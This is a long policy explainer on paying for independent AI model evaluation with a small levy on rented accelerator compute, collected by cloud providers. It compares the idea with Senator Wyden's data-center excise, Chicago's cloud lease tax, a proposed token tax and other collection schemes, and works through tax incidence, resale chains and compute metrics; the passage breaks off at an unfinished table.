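# Collecting a levy for AI evaluation through cloud providers

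## What a levy on rented AI compute is, and who has proposed something like it

A levy on rented AI compute, or computing power, is a small compulsory charge on renting the specialized chips that train and run AI. The cloud provider that rents out the chips would add the charge to the customer's bill and pass the money to the state, much as an airline adds ticket tax to a fare. The state would spend the money on independent tests of the most capable AI models. So far the levy is only a design, but it uses familiar features of older taxes, and American politicians proposed several taxes in 2026 that partly resemble it.

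### Chips, clouds and developers

An accelerator is a chip designed to do many AI calculations at once. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications don't depend on each other's results. A chip with thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel can therefore do them far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for video games, are the best known accelerators. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A single accelerator can do only a small part of the work, so developers connect thousands of them and run one training job across them all for weeks or months.

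Many users of accelerators rent them from a compute provider, a business that operates data centers full of the chips and sells access over a network. The largest providers, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer companies that rent out little besides accelerators, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. The natural unit of sale is the accelerator-hour, meaning one accelerator available to one customer for one hour, although big customers usually sign contracts that run for years. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* puts hyperscalers' spending on data centers in 2026 at roughly $700 billion.

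A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from cloud companies, while Google trains on its own chips in its own buildings and so receives no rental bill. A levy on rentals alone would apply to Anthropic but miss much of Google's work. Any serious version therefore needs a separate rule for self-supply, the use of accelerators by the company that owns or operates them.

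A levy on rented compute also has a practical advantage, because companies pay for compute whether or not they make a profit. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. A tax on profits would therefore collect nothing from several of the companies whose models an evaluator would most want to test.

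### What evaluators do, and who pays them

Evaluation here means that someone other than the developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or behavior. Testers check whether the model can break into a company's network or help a novice make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its users or evades supervision when it can. They set the model tasks, give it tools and many attempts, and often ask the developer to switch off the safeguards, because they learn little about what a model can do when it refuses.

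Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the government's science and technology department, is the best-known public evaluator. It tests leading systems before their release, advises ministries in Britain and allied countries, and has more than £15 million for research grants on top of its in-house work. Such evaluation costs little by the industry's standards. The British government gave the institute's predecessor, a taskforce, an initial £100 million in 2023, and the US Congress allowed the institute's American counterpart up to $10 million in the 2024 budget. These were starting sums that covered more than testing, so they support only a rough estimate that a well-staffed national evaluator probably costs tens of millions of dollars a year. The arithmetic below assumes a levy meant to raise $100 million a year, a round figure that would leave some money for independent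 testers outside government.

The easiest source of money for AI evaluation is the developer itself, but an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has reason to keep the developer happy. A harsh finding may lose the evaluator its next contract, since the developer can look for a more lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the issuers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later defaulted. This bias doesn't require anyone to lie. A tester decides which tests to run, how long to keep trying after the model fails, and how to word an ambiguous result, and can favor the developer in each of these decisions.

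Public evaluators partly share this problem. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the institute's Alignment Project, about a fifth of a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI act as its makers intend. The money doesn't pay for tests of OpenAI's models, and a pooled fund with several donors is much safer than a fee. Still, the institute's job includes testing the leading developers' models, and it now runs a program that depends partly on voluntary funding from one of them.

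There is a case for letting AI developers pay their evaluators directly. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and licensing and legal liability keep most of those audits honest enough. A developer may also open its systems more readily to an evaluator it has hired. Under a levy, the developer still pays, through its compute bill, but has no say over which evaluator gets the money. General taxation could make evaluators just as independent of developers, but taxpayers at large would bear the cost and evaluators would have to secure their budgets every year. None of these funding methods guarantees access, because a developer can refuse to hand over its model unless some other law obliges it to cooperate.

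### The design in five steps

In its simplest form the levy would work like this:

1. A customer rents accelerators, and the amount passes a threshold. The threshold is there to leave out students, hospitals and small firms.
2. The compute provider establishes who the customer is and who controls it, so that a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large order among several subsidiaries.
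3. The provider calculates the levy and adds it to the bill as a separate line.
4. The provider files a return and remits the money to the state. This makes it the collector, the party that answers to the tax authority for the sum, whoever bears the cost in the end.
5. The state pays evaluators out of the proceeds, which the law reserves for that use.

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators for a 30-day month. That makes 7.2 million accelerator-hours. At $3 an hour the rent is $21.6 million, and a levy of 0.5% adds $108,000. The customer pays $21,708,000, and the provider keeps the rent and sends the $108,000 on. (The price and the rate are inventions for the sake of the sum.)

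At 0.5%, the state would need $20 billion a year of taxable rentals to raise $100 million. Comparing that with the $700 billion of data center construction makes the target look somewhat easier to reach than it is, because construction spending is not rental income and the hyperscalers keep much of the capacity for themselves.

### Senator Wyden's data-center tax

The closest proposal in American politics to a levy on rented AI compute comes from Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax law. In August 2026 Wyden published a white paper by the committee's Democratic staff. It would withdraw existing tax breaks from new data centers, including the immediate write-off of the full cost of equipment. It would also create the Data Center Public Investment tax, an excise, which is a tax on a particular good, service or activity. Data-center operators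 in the United States would pay it on their gross receipts, meaning their sales before deducting costs.

The staff define the operator as the party that runs and maintains the facility and can sell its services. This is often the legal owner, but if the owner leases the building to someone else who runs it, the tenant owes the tax. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments of companies that do not sell cloud or AI services, and small local operators, provided they do not sell to a hyperscaler. They would also reduce the tax on older equipment, except for the largest companies. In their example, a data center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would have its tax cut by 20%, the older assets' share of the total. The staff add a minimum for the biggest operators and customers, calculated from a data center's costs, so that a company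 serving only itself cannot report no sales.

The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff specify only "a low single-digit rate". The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, described the rate as undefined. If the rate were 2% and the provider passed all of it on, the customer in the example above would pay an extra $432,000 for the month, four times the illustrative levy.

Besides their size, the two charges differ in what they cover and in the provider's role. Wyden's tax would apply to whatever a large data center sells, so it could cover a business that stores family photographs as easily as one that trains a frontier model. The data center's operator would owe the tax. The levy would cover only accelerators, above a threshold that depends on the customer, and the provider would collect it. Economists have objected to taxing gross receipts, perhaps most vocally Michel (2026) in *Senator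 Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*. Some of their objections would also apply to a compute levy.

In August, the use of the revenue was still formally undecided. The staff invited comments on it until the end of the month and recorded Wyden's view that one priority should be direct help for people harmed by AI's economic effects. But Public Citizen, a consumer group sympathetic to the proposal, wanted to use revenue to lower household electricity rates, and suggested an additional tax on energy in its *Response to Senator Wyden's data center tax proposal* (2026).

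The staff had promised a discussion draft for the fall, and it appeared on October 23. The accompanying announcement, the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), says the excise would fund assistance for workers but gives no rate. On the same day, Wyden released a separate draft bill with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren to extend unemployment insurance and pay "transition wages" to people who retrain after AI displaces them. The discussion draft is open to debate, so an advocate of evaluation could still ask for a share of the revenue. But by October the revenue had a proposed use, which had not quite been settled in August.

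Eleven days later Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will hold 54 of the 100 Senate seats, and Wyden will become chairman of the Finance Committee in January 2027, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). Wyden wrote the tax, and his committee would have to consider it. This puts him in a much better position to advance it, but it may still fail. He told reporters that his party's two top health-care priorities were to reverse cuts to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and to extend subsidies for private health plans. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of ten more years of those subsidies at $350 billion, and Wyden did not specify how Democrats would pay. Any new revenue will have many competing uses. President Trump can also veto a tax bill, and Democrats will be 13 senators short of the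 67 needed to override a veto when all 100 vote.

### Electricity taxes and the wider menu

Other lawmakers have sought to tax electricity use. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment and, in the same budget deal, imposed the country's first excise tax on the electricity that data centers consume.

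Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has a bill in Congress for a federal version, at one cent per kilowatt-hour according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. An accelerator might draw about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. On that assumption, the customer with 10,000 accelerators would use 10.8 million kilowatt-hours in the month, and the tax would come to $108,000, the same as the illustrative levy. A charge on AI computing of about the size that evaluation would need is therefore already before Congress. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Salinas's office, would divide the proceeds among existing federal trust funds rather than spend them on evaluation, with one fifth going to the Superfund that cleans up hazardous-waste sites.

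Ramzanali's survey, which the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published in October 2026, is the best overview of the other proposals. It sorts 34 options into six families: ten taxes on data centers, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms. It does not list a levy on rented compute separately, but three of the data-center options are similar. The first is a gross receipts tax, the category that includes Wyden's excise. The second is a cloud computing tax, which is closest in what it would tax, since rented accelerators are a cloud service. The third is an expansion of the Universal Service Fund, the American program that subsidizes telephone and internet connections for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telephone companies pay into that fund and usually recover the cost through a line on the customer's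 bill, which makes it the closest model for how the levy would be collected. The token tax, a charge on the fragments of text that a model processes and generates, is less similar and falls under taxes on AI companies and their products.

Ramzanali gives reasons for taxing AI besides revenue: to make data centers bear the costs they impose on their neighbors, to discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and to check the power of large companies. None of the 34 titles mentions safety testing. Similarly, in the summer, Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) described progressives' plans as ways to spread the wealth of the AI boom.

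Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, include taxes on the computing power that builds or runs AI among the ideas in circulation. They complain that the debate has moved to which tax to choose before lawmakers have settled what they want one to achieve. The levy at least has a defined purpose, which is to pay for a particular service whose cost can be estimated.

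No known law or bill charges rented compute through the cloud provider and reserves the money for testing AI models. Anyone drafting one would have to combine existing pieces, taking the billing and the monthly or quarterly return from ordinary excise taxes and the duty to identify the customer from the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. Wyden's staff have already drafted a way to handle companies that supply their own compute. Federal trust funds, of the kind Salinas uses, show how Congress can reserve a tax for a particular purpose.

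## Who pays and who collects: the cloud provider as tax collector

"Paying" a tax can mean three different things. The party that is liable owes the money by law, and the tax authority can pursue it if the money doesn't arrive. The party that remits sends the money in. The party that bears the cost ends up poorer than it would have been without the tax. For a levy on rented compute, the obvious arrangement is to make the customer liable and have the cloud provider remit. The provider would also be liable for anything it collected or should have collected. A legislature can decide who is liable and who remits, but it has little control over who bears the cost.

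A customer that rents 10,000 accelerators for a month at $21.6 million owes a levy of 0.5%, or $108,000. If the provider cuts the rent by $40,000 to avoid losing the customer, the levy falls slightly, to $107,800. The provider remits the full levy, but the customer bears 63% of it, spending $67,800 more than it would have without the levy, and the provider bears the rest by keeping $40,000 less.

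Economists call that 63% the pass-through. For a small tax in a competitive market they have a simple formula for it:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

An elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% higher price leads providers to offer 3% more accelerators and customers to rent 1% fewer, pass-through to customers is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%. This share is the same whoever is liable for the levy or remits it. In a shortage, when providers have a fixed number of chips and a queue of customers, supply elasticity is close to zero and providers would bear most of the levy. Over several years, providers can build fewer data centers, which shifts more of the levy to customers.

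Something like the shortage case happened in the United States in the summer of 2011, when Congress let the federal taxes on air tickets lapse for about two weeks. Airlines could hardly change the number of seats in that time. Passengers are liable for those taxes, but most of the big airlines raised their fares by roughly the amount of the missing tax, so passengers paid about what they had paid before.

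### What a levy needs from the provider

If the choice of collector barely affects who bears the cost, the reasons for choosing the cloud provider must be administrative. Employers withhold income tax and shops collect sales tax for the same reasons. There are far fewer shops than shoppers, and shops already record each sale and receive the payment. A cloud provider likewise meters each customer's usage for billing and receives the payment.

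*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for using compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation. It concerns safety rules rather than taxes, but much of its argument also applies to a levy. One provider typically serves several AI companies, and far fewer businesses can supply compute at the scale frontier AI needs than there are banks. Governments already rely on banks to keep records and identify customers. The paper assigns compute providers four capacities, and a levy needs only some of them.

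As a *securer*, the provider protects buildings, networks and customers' models from thieves. This role is unrelated to collecting a levy.

As a *record keeper*, the cloud provider stores information about who its customers are and how much computing they use. A levy depends entirely on these records. Heim and colleagues rate record keeping "highly feasible" because providers already do it.

As a *verifier*, the provider also actively checks the customer's identity, the kind of job running, the amount of computation it used, or details of the code and data. A levy with a threshold requires the identity check, but the provider needs to check the kind of job only if the law treats some jobs differently. The provider can bill correctly without inspecting code or data. This matters because Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that providers could not verify such details without seeing them directly.

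As an *enforcer*, the provider cuts off or limits a customer who breaks the rules. Providers can do this easily, and presumably do it to customers who ignore their bills. But there is no reason to give them a public power to do it over an unpaid levy. The tax authority has its own ways to recover arrears, and a cloud company that could shut down a competitor's training run over a disputed $108,000 would have far too much leverage.

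So a levy needs roughly one and a half of the four. It requires less of cloud providers than most of what Heim and colleagues discuss, such as refusing compute to a developer without a license.

The provider would still have to change its billing software, file returns and deal with auditors. Governments sometimes compensate collectors for this work. Chicago shops, for instance, may keep one cent of the city's 15-cent tax on each checkout bag.

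### A token tax collected by the cloud

The closest published design to this levy is an AI tax that cloud companies would help to collect. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge that AI companies would owe on the tokens (fragments of text) they sell to final consumers. It is meant to replace revenue that governments may lose as AI displaces workers, not to fund safety testing.

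In their procedure the cloud provider stands between the model company and the government. It runs the model on the company's behalf, collects the count of billed tokens, works out the tax and reports it. The difficulty is that the model company controls the count and would owe less if it were lower. The same sentence can be cut into tokens in several valid ways. A company can also secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one it advertises, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model generates while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues therefore have the provider try up to three methods:

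1. **Token audit.** The provider checks the reported count against its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. **Norm rate.** If that fails, the provider charges a standard amount based on the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses per run, with separate rates for different languages. Irwin and colleagues take the idea from Norway, which has used norm prices in taxing oil.
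3. **White-box audit.** If that fails too, the company must show outside auditors how the model generates its output, which settles the count but exposes trade secrets.

Irwin and colleagues call both the token audit and the norm rate unsolved problems. Auditors can't yet reliably verify token counts from outside, and a norm rate needs constantly updated averages and proof of which model ran. They write that the white-box audit, which they designed as a last resort, would be necessary for now.

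A levy on rent would need none of the three. They exist because the cloud provider has to establish a quantity that another company controls, whereas the rent is on the provider's own invoice. It wouldn't matter how the customer's model splits text into tokens, or whether the customer runs a language model at all. An ordinary audit of the provider's sales ledger and usage meters would be enough. A standard amount may still be useful where there is no invoice, as when a company runs its own chips. Irwin and colleagues concede that a tax on computing operations may be easier to audit than their token tax. They prefer tokens mainly because they think tokens track economic value better, which is a reason to tax tokens but doesn't make the tax easier to collect.

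A levy on rent is simpler than the token tax, but under the levy the cloud provider reports its own sales instead of confirming another company's. The best available check is the customer's accounts, which should show the same payment as an expense. Tax inspectors can compare the two sets of books, which works well when the companies are independent and less well when one owns part of the other.

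### Chicago's cloud tax

Chicago already taxes rented computing through the provider, at thirty times the levy's illustrative rate. The city taxes the rental of personal property, which has included time on other people's computers since 1974. The Chicago Department of Finance's *Nonpossessory Computer Leases* (2015) confirms that the tax covers both rented processing power and software that runs in the cloud. A nonpossessory computer lease is the city's term for renting a computer that stays with its owner. EY's *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes* (2026) records that the rate rose from 11% to 15% in January 2026. If all the use took place in Chicago, the customer with 10,000 accelerators would owe $3.24 million for the month.

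Under the Municipal Code of Chicago, the customer owes the tax, but the provider must collect it with each rental payment and hold it in trust until sending it to the city. If the provider doesn't collect the tax, the customer still owes it. A provider with too little connection to Chicago has no duty to collect, so its customer files a return and pays the city directly. A compute levy could copy this rule, so that a customer would still owe the levy if its provider was careless or foreign.

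The tax depends on where the customer uses the computer, regardless of where the machine is. A company with staff both inside and outside the city divides its bill between the two. The Chicago Department of Finance presumes that each person with a login uses the service at their main office, but accepts any other reasonable method that the company's records support. If 200 of a customer's 1,000 users work in Chicago, the city taxes a fifth of the rent, and the $3.24 million becomes $648,000. The provider often can't know this split, so it may rely on the customer's figures or estimates. In some situations, it can accept a certificate in which the customer agrees to pay the city directly.

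Counting logins makes sense for office software but much less for a training run, in which a dozen engineers may start a job that occupies 10,000 accelerators for a month. The engineers' locations are a poor guide to where the computing took place or who benefited from it. Under a national levy, this problem would arise only for cross-border rentals.

Chicago is also arguing about who pays. Mayor Brandon Johnson wants to raise the rate to 20% in 2027, which would bring in an estimated $234 million. His press office says that large corporations generate 77% of the revenue and that Google and Amazon are among the biggest payers. Gorcyca, in *Mayor Wants to Raise Chicago's Rental Tax to 20%*, replies that the code obliges renters to pay, so the cost falls on residents and businesses. Neither argument establishes who bears the cost, because Google can remit a large sum and still pass the cost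 on to its customers, and the code settles only who is liable. Gorcyca's conclusion is probably right for a different reason. Cloud companies sell the same product everywhere, so they have little reason to lower their prices for one city, and pass-through in Chicago should be close to complete. A national levy would leave providers fewer other places to sell, and they might bear more of it.

The increase looks unlikely for now. In November a majority of the city's aldermen refused to support it, and the law that set the 15% rate also barred any rise before 2028. According to CBS News' *Mayor Johnson revises 2027 Chicago budget plan* on November 25, Johnson's revised budget as a whole was still unlikely to win a majority.

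### Marketplaces, airlines and stock exchanges

Three other American charges show how much the arrangement can vary. The last column of the table applies each rate to the same $21.6 million bill.

| Charge | Who is liable | Who remits | Rate | On $21.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago lease tax | Customer | Provider | 15% | $3,240,000 |
| Sales tax through an online marketplace | Varies by state | Marketplace | Varies; 8% assumed | $1,728,000 |
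| Air-ticket excise | Passenger | Airline | 7.5%, plus about $5 per flight segment | $1,620,000 before the flat charge |
| Section 31 fee on share sales | Exchange | Exchange | $20.60 per million dollars | $445 |

For decades, an American state could require an online shop to collect its sales tax only if the shop had a physical presence there. The Supreme Court removed that limit in 2018. Rather than pursue many small sellers individually, states then made Amazon, eBay, Etsy and similar marketplaces collect the tax on sales by the independent merchants who use their sites. The marketplace often never owns or touches the goods, but it can collect the tax because it handles the payment and knows the delivery address. The equivalent for accelerators would be a website on which many small owners rent out their chips. A legislature could require the site, rather than the owners, to collect the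 levy.

The excise tax on airline tickets is an older example. A passenger owes 7.5% of a domestic fare, and the airline adds it to the price and deposits the money with the Treasury every few weeks. Under federal law, managers who willfully keep the tax they have collected can owe all of it personally, even if the company goes bankrupt. A similar rule would give the finance director of a struggling cloud company a strong reason not to borrow from the levy.

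Section 31 of the Securities Exchange Act works differently, because the collectors are themselves liable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, charges a fee on most sales of shares. The stock exchanges owe the fee on trades made on them, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, owes it on trades made elsewhere. According to the SEC's guidance for firms, brokers and their customers have no obligation under Section 31. But the exchanges have adopted rules to recover the money from brokers, and brokers generally recover it from customers, often under the inaccurate label "SEC fee". The law neither requires nor forbids passing the fee on in this way, according to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Reforming the Section 31 Fee Framework* (2025). An investor who sells $10,000 of shares will typically see a charge of about 21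 cents.

Exchanges also have little control over how much they owe. They file their sales data within ten business days of the end of each month, and the SEC calculates the bill, according to OMB.report, an online archive of federal paperwork. The SEC also sets the rate. For 2026, it had an appropriation of $2.149 billion and expected about $104 trillion of sales over the rest of the fiscal year, which gave a rate of $20.60 per million dollars of sales.

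This method matches the fee to a budget, but it has produced an unstable rate. The fee was $8.00 per million until May 2024, then $27.80, then zero from May 2025, and the current rate took effect in April 2026, according to the SEC (2026). The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation blames the law, under which the SEC must wait for Congress to pass a full-year budget before it can adjust the rate. Collectors of a compute levy would probably prefer a fixed percentage, because they sign multi-year contracts and their customers will want to know the price.

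### The collector's own interests

A cloud company may care a great deal which AI developer gets the larger bill, unlike an airline, which is indifferent to which passengers pay the ticket tax. Microsoft has a large investment in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google also provides cloud computing to Anthropic and competes with it. Heim and colleagues noted that by 2024, competition authorities in the United States and Britain were looking into ties of this kind. It is fair to ask whether such companies should collect a charge from developers they partly own and from others they compete with.

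The crudest abuse would be to leave the levy off a favored developer's bill, but the cloud company would risk more than it gained. If it owned 15% of the developer, omitting the $108,000 would enrich the developer by that amount and the cloud company, through its shares, by $16,200. The cloud company might then have to pay the whole $108,000 itself, plus a penalty. Under Chicago's rule the developer would still owe the money too, so it would benefit only until an inspector compared the two companies' books. At a rate of 0.5%, ordinary audits and penalties should be enough to deter this.

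If the provider decides which customers are over the threshold, or how much proof they must supply to claim an exemption, it can be lenient with allies and strict with rivals. The remedy is to remove this discretion. The law would fix the rate, the tax authority would keep the list of customers above the threshold, and the provider would only apply the rate and the list. The authority could even calculate the bill from the provider's usage data, as the SEC does for the exchanges.

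None of this addresses the price of the compute. A cloud company that rents accelerators to its affiliate at $2 an hour instead of $3 reduces the month's rent to $14.4 million and the levy to $72,000. No company would give up $7.2 million in rent just to save its affiliate $36,000 in levy. But cloud companies have other reasons to offer cheap compute, including free credits, to developers they invest in, and every discount shrinks the levy, intentionally or not. Chicago's tax has the same gap because it applies to payments, so the city collects nothing on a free trial. Where the parties are related, a compute levy would need either a rule that substitutes the market price or a charge per accelerator-hour, which doesn't depend on the price.

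The large cloud companies would certainly lobby over the rate, the threshold and the definition of an accelerator, and audits would not stop them. As collectors of the levy, they would have a plausible claim to be consulted, and lawmakers should expect some of their advice about what is technically possible to be self-serving.

Two things limit this conflict, however. A provider already knows how much compute its customers use, so it learns nothing new about its rivals by collecting the levy, as long as the authority doesn't share one provider's returns with another. The provider also has no say in which evaluator gets the money or which models the evaluator tests. The design would be indefensible if Google could choose who tests Anthropic's models because it had collected Anthropic's levy.

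### Resellers and sub-leases

The hardest practical case is compute that is resold several times before anyone uses it. Suppose a neocloud rents the 10,000 accelerators to a hyperscaler for $18 million, the hyperscaler rents them to a broker for $20 million, and the broker rents them to a developer for $21.6 million. If every seller adds 0.5%, the state collects $90,000, $100,000 and $108,000 on the same chips in the same month. The total is $298,000, or nearly 1.4% of the developer's rent. The burden would grow with the number of middlemen, which would give hyperscalers a reason to own their chips rather than rent them.

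Chicago deals with this by exempting the first rental when a customer rents something in order to rent out "the same property". The Chicago Department of Finance reads the exemption narrowly, so a company that rents cloud infrastructure, builds an application on it and sells subscriptions has transformed what it rented and owes the tax on its own rent. Applied to accelerators, the rule works sensibly in the easy cases. A broker who resells raw accelerator-hours is a middleman and collects the levy from the next customer. A developer that sells access to a chatbot is the final user of the chips, as is a company that runs other people's models on rented accelerators and charges by the token. The harder cases are in between, such as a firm that rents out accelerators together with its own scheduling software and a team of engineers. The law would need a test for when the extras amount to a different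 product, and companies would arrange their contracts around it.

The exemption also concentrates risk at the end of the chain. Only the broker collects, so if the broker takes the developer's $108,000 and disappears, the state loses all of it. Value-added taxes limit this risk by collecting part of the tax at each sale. Each seller charges the tax in full but subtracts what it paid to its own supplier. Here the neocloud would remit $90,000, the hyperscaler $10,000 and the broker $8,000. The total is still $108,000, but if the broker disappears, the state loses only $8,000. This method requires more paperwork, and resellers whose customers all fall below the threshold would need refunds, which attract fraud. Since a compute levy would involve few large sellers, it may be simpler to exempt only resellers that have registered with the tax authority and posted a bond, and to charge everyone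 else as a final user.

Thresholds make resale even harder to handle. Suppose the levy begins at one million accelerator-hours a month. Our developer needs 7.2 million and buys them as eight lots of 900,000 from eight different brokers. Each broker sees a customer below the threshold, so none adds the levy. The opposite problem arises when a broker rents all 10,000 accelerators and divides them among 500 university laboratories that are meant to be exempt. A levy on the broker's purchase would fall on all of them.

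No single collector can correct this, because each sees only its own sales. Heim and colleagues make a similar point about safety rules, which a developer could dodge by spreading its work over several providers, and they recommend standard reports that an authority can combine. For the levy, every seller in the chain would report each large customer's accelerator-hours under a common identifier, even if the customer's purchases from that seller were below the threshold. The tax authority would add up the developer's eight purchases and bill it for the shortfall. It could do so only if the developer, and not just the brokers, were liable for the levy.

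## What is counted: money spent, chip-hours or processing power, and from what size

Before a tax authority can add up what a developer bought from eight brokers, the law has to specify whether to count dollars, hours of chip time or processing power. The choice matters because Nvidia's newer chips do more than twice the work of the ones before them, and chip rents moved sharply in 2026.

### Three ways to calculate the levy

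The simplest base is money. If S is what a customer spends on renting accelerators in a year, T is the threshold and r is the rate, the levy L is

L = r × max(0, S − T)

The "max" means that a customer below the threshold owes nothing, instead of a negative amount. Above it, the customer owes the levy only on the excess. A law could instead charge the whole bill once the customer crosses the line, but that creates a cliff. With a threshold of $100 million and a rate of 0.5%, a customer would owe nothing at $100 million and $500,000 one dollar later. (The levy of $108,000 a month in the earlier examples is right for a customer that has already used up its threshold for the year.)

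A levy on accelerator-hours works like a fuel tax of so many cents per gallon:

L = h × max(0, H − T)

H is the number of accelerators multiplied by the number of hours the customer has them, h is a charge in cents per hour, and T is now a number of hours.

The last option weights each hour by the power of the chip:

P = sum of (TPP × hours) over all the accelerators

L = p × max(0, P − T)

Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of a chip's processing power used in US export controls. T is now measured in TPP-hours, and p is a charge per TPP-hour.

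### How to work out a chip's TPP

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. According to Nvidia's specifications, its B200 accelerator can do about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. On 16-bit numbers the B200 is half as fast, and 2,250 × 16 again gives 36,000. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip's TPP from doubling just because it uses less precise numbers.

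The export rules count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The rules disregard the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. The older H100 scores about 15,800.

Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, applicants for an export license already add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment. A levy would also require multiplying that total by time, because TPP is a rate, like horsepower.

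TPP measures a chip's theoretical peak speed, but customers also pay for other features. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but much more memory, which makes it better at running large models. The B300 is no faster than the B200 on 16-bit numbers, but it is about 50% faster on 4-bit ones, so its TPP is about 50% higher. A B300 customer that never uses 4-bit arithmetic would still pay the levy on that extra processing power.

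### What accelerators cost to rent

The H100 dates from 2022, but it has the best price records. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual deals with neoclouds stood at $2.74 per hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, 29% more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found that, as of May, hyperscalers advertised the same chip at three to six times the lowest neocloud price.

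The B200 is harder to price. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $3.68 an hour in the spring, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. On November 28, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $9.52. The two figures come from different methods, and the second is an "implied" price, which is a looser guide than a record of deals. Sarı's November median for the newest chips was $5.45, but that group includes a gaming card.

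Still, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) also reports that rents rose during 2026, so the increase was not just a matter of method. The market may since have turned. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus, and *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for chips of the B200's generation from $15.50 to about $11.

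### One customer, three bills

If the customer with 10,000 accelerators rents H100s for a whole year at $2.74 an hour each, it uses 87.6 million accelerator-hours and spends $240 million. A 0.5% levy on spending above $100 million would be 0.005 × $140 million, or about $700,000.

For a fair comparison, the other two bases should give this customer the same bill. A charge of 1.37 cents per accelerator-hour above 36.5 million hours would do this, as would 87 cents per million TPP-hours above 580 billion TPP-hours. The table keeps these rates and thresholds fixed and varies only the chips.

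| What the customer rents for a year | Levy on money | Levy on accelerator-hours | Levy on TPP-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s at $2.74 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| 10,000 B200s at $3.68 | $1.11 million | $700,000 | $2.24 million |
| 10,000 B200s at $9.52 | $3.67 million | $700,000 | $2.24 million |
| 4,389 B200s at $9.52 | $1.33 million | $27,000 | $700,000 |

A simple count of chip-hours is the weakest of the three bases. The 4,389 B200s in the last row have the same total TPP as the 10,000 H100s in the first, so a customer who switched to the newer chips would cut an hourly levy by 96% without losing any processing power. Frontier developers are usually among the first to get new chips, so an hourly charge would be lightest for the companies whose models most need testing. The law would also have to define what counts as one accelerator, since a B200 is two pieces of silicon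 in one package.

Choosing between money and processing power is harder. The levy on money more than triples between the second and third rows, although the customer uses the same machines. But it never exceeds half a percent of what the customer spends, and the provider can work it out from the invoice. A levy on TPP-hours needs an official list of chips and their ratings. Compiling it would be manageable, since perhaps a few dozen chip models are in large-scale use, but Google and Amazon would have to certify figures for the chips they design themselves.

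### The size of the market and the rate it implies

The rate depends on the budget and the taxable base:

rate = money needed ÷ spending above the thresholds

A levy of 0.1% on $200 billion of such spending would raise $200 million a year. A rate of 0.05% would raise $100 million, the target used so far.

There seems to be no published estimate of what customers spend on renting accelerators. The large figures in the news are for investment. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few hyperscalers will spend $581 billion on capital expenditures in 2026. Neither that figure nor the $700 billion from Wyden's staff can be used as an estimate of rent, partly because a chip bought in 2026 will earn rent for several years.

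Worldwide rental spending can also be estimated roughly from chip numbers and prices. Renting one million H100s around the clock for a year at $2.74 an hour each costs $24 billion. One million B200s at $9.52 an hour cost $83 billion. Nvidia alone sells several million data-center accelerators a year, though many never reach the rental market. For worldwide rentals, $100 billion a year seems a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If 60% of that is above customers' thresholds, the taxable base is $60 billion.

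| Spending above the thresholds | Rate to raise $100 million | Rate to raise $200 million |
|---|---|---|
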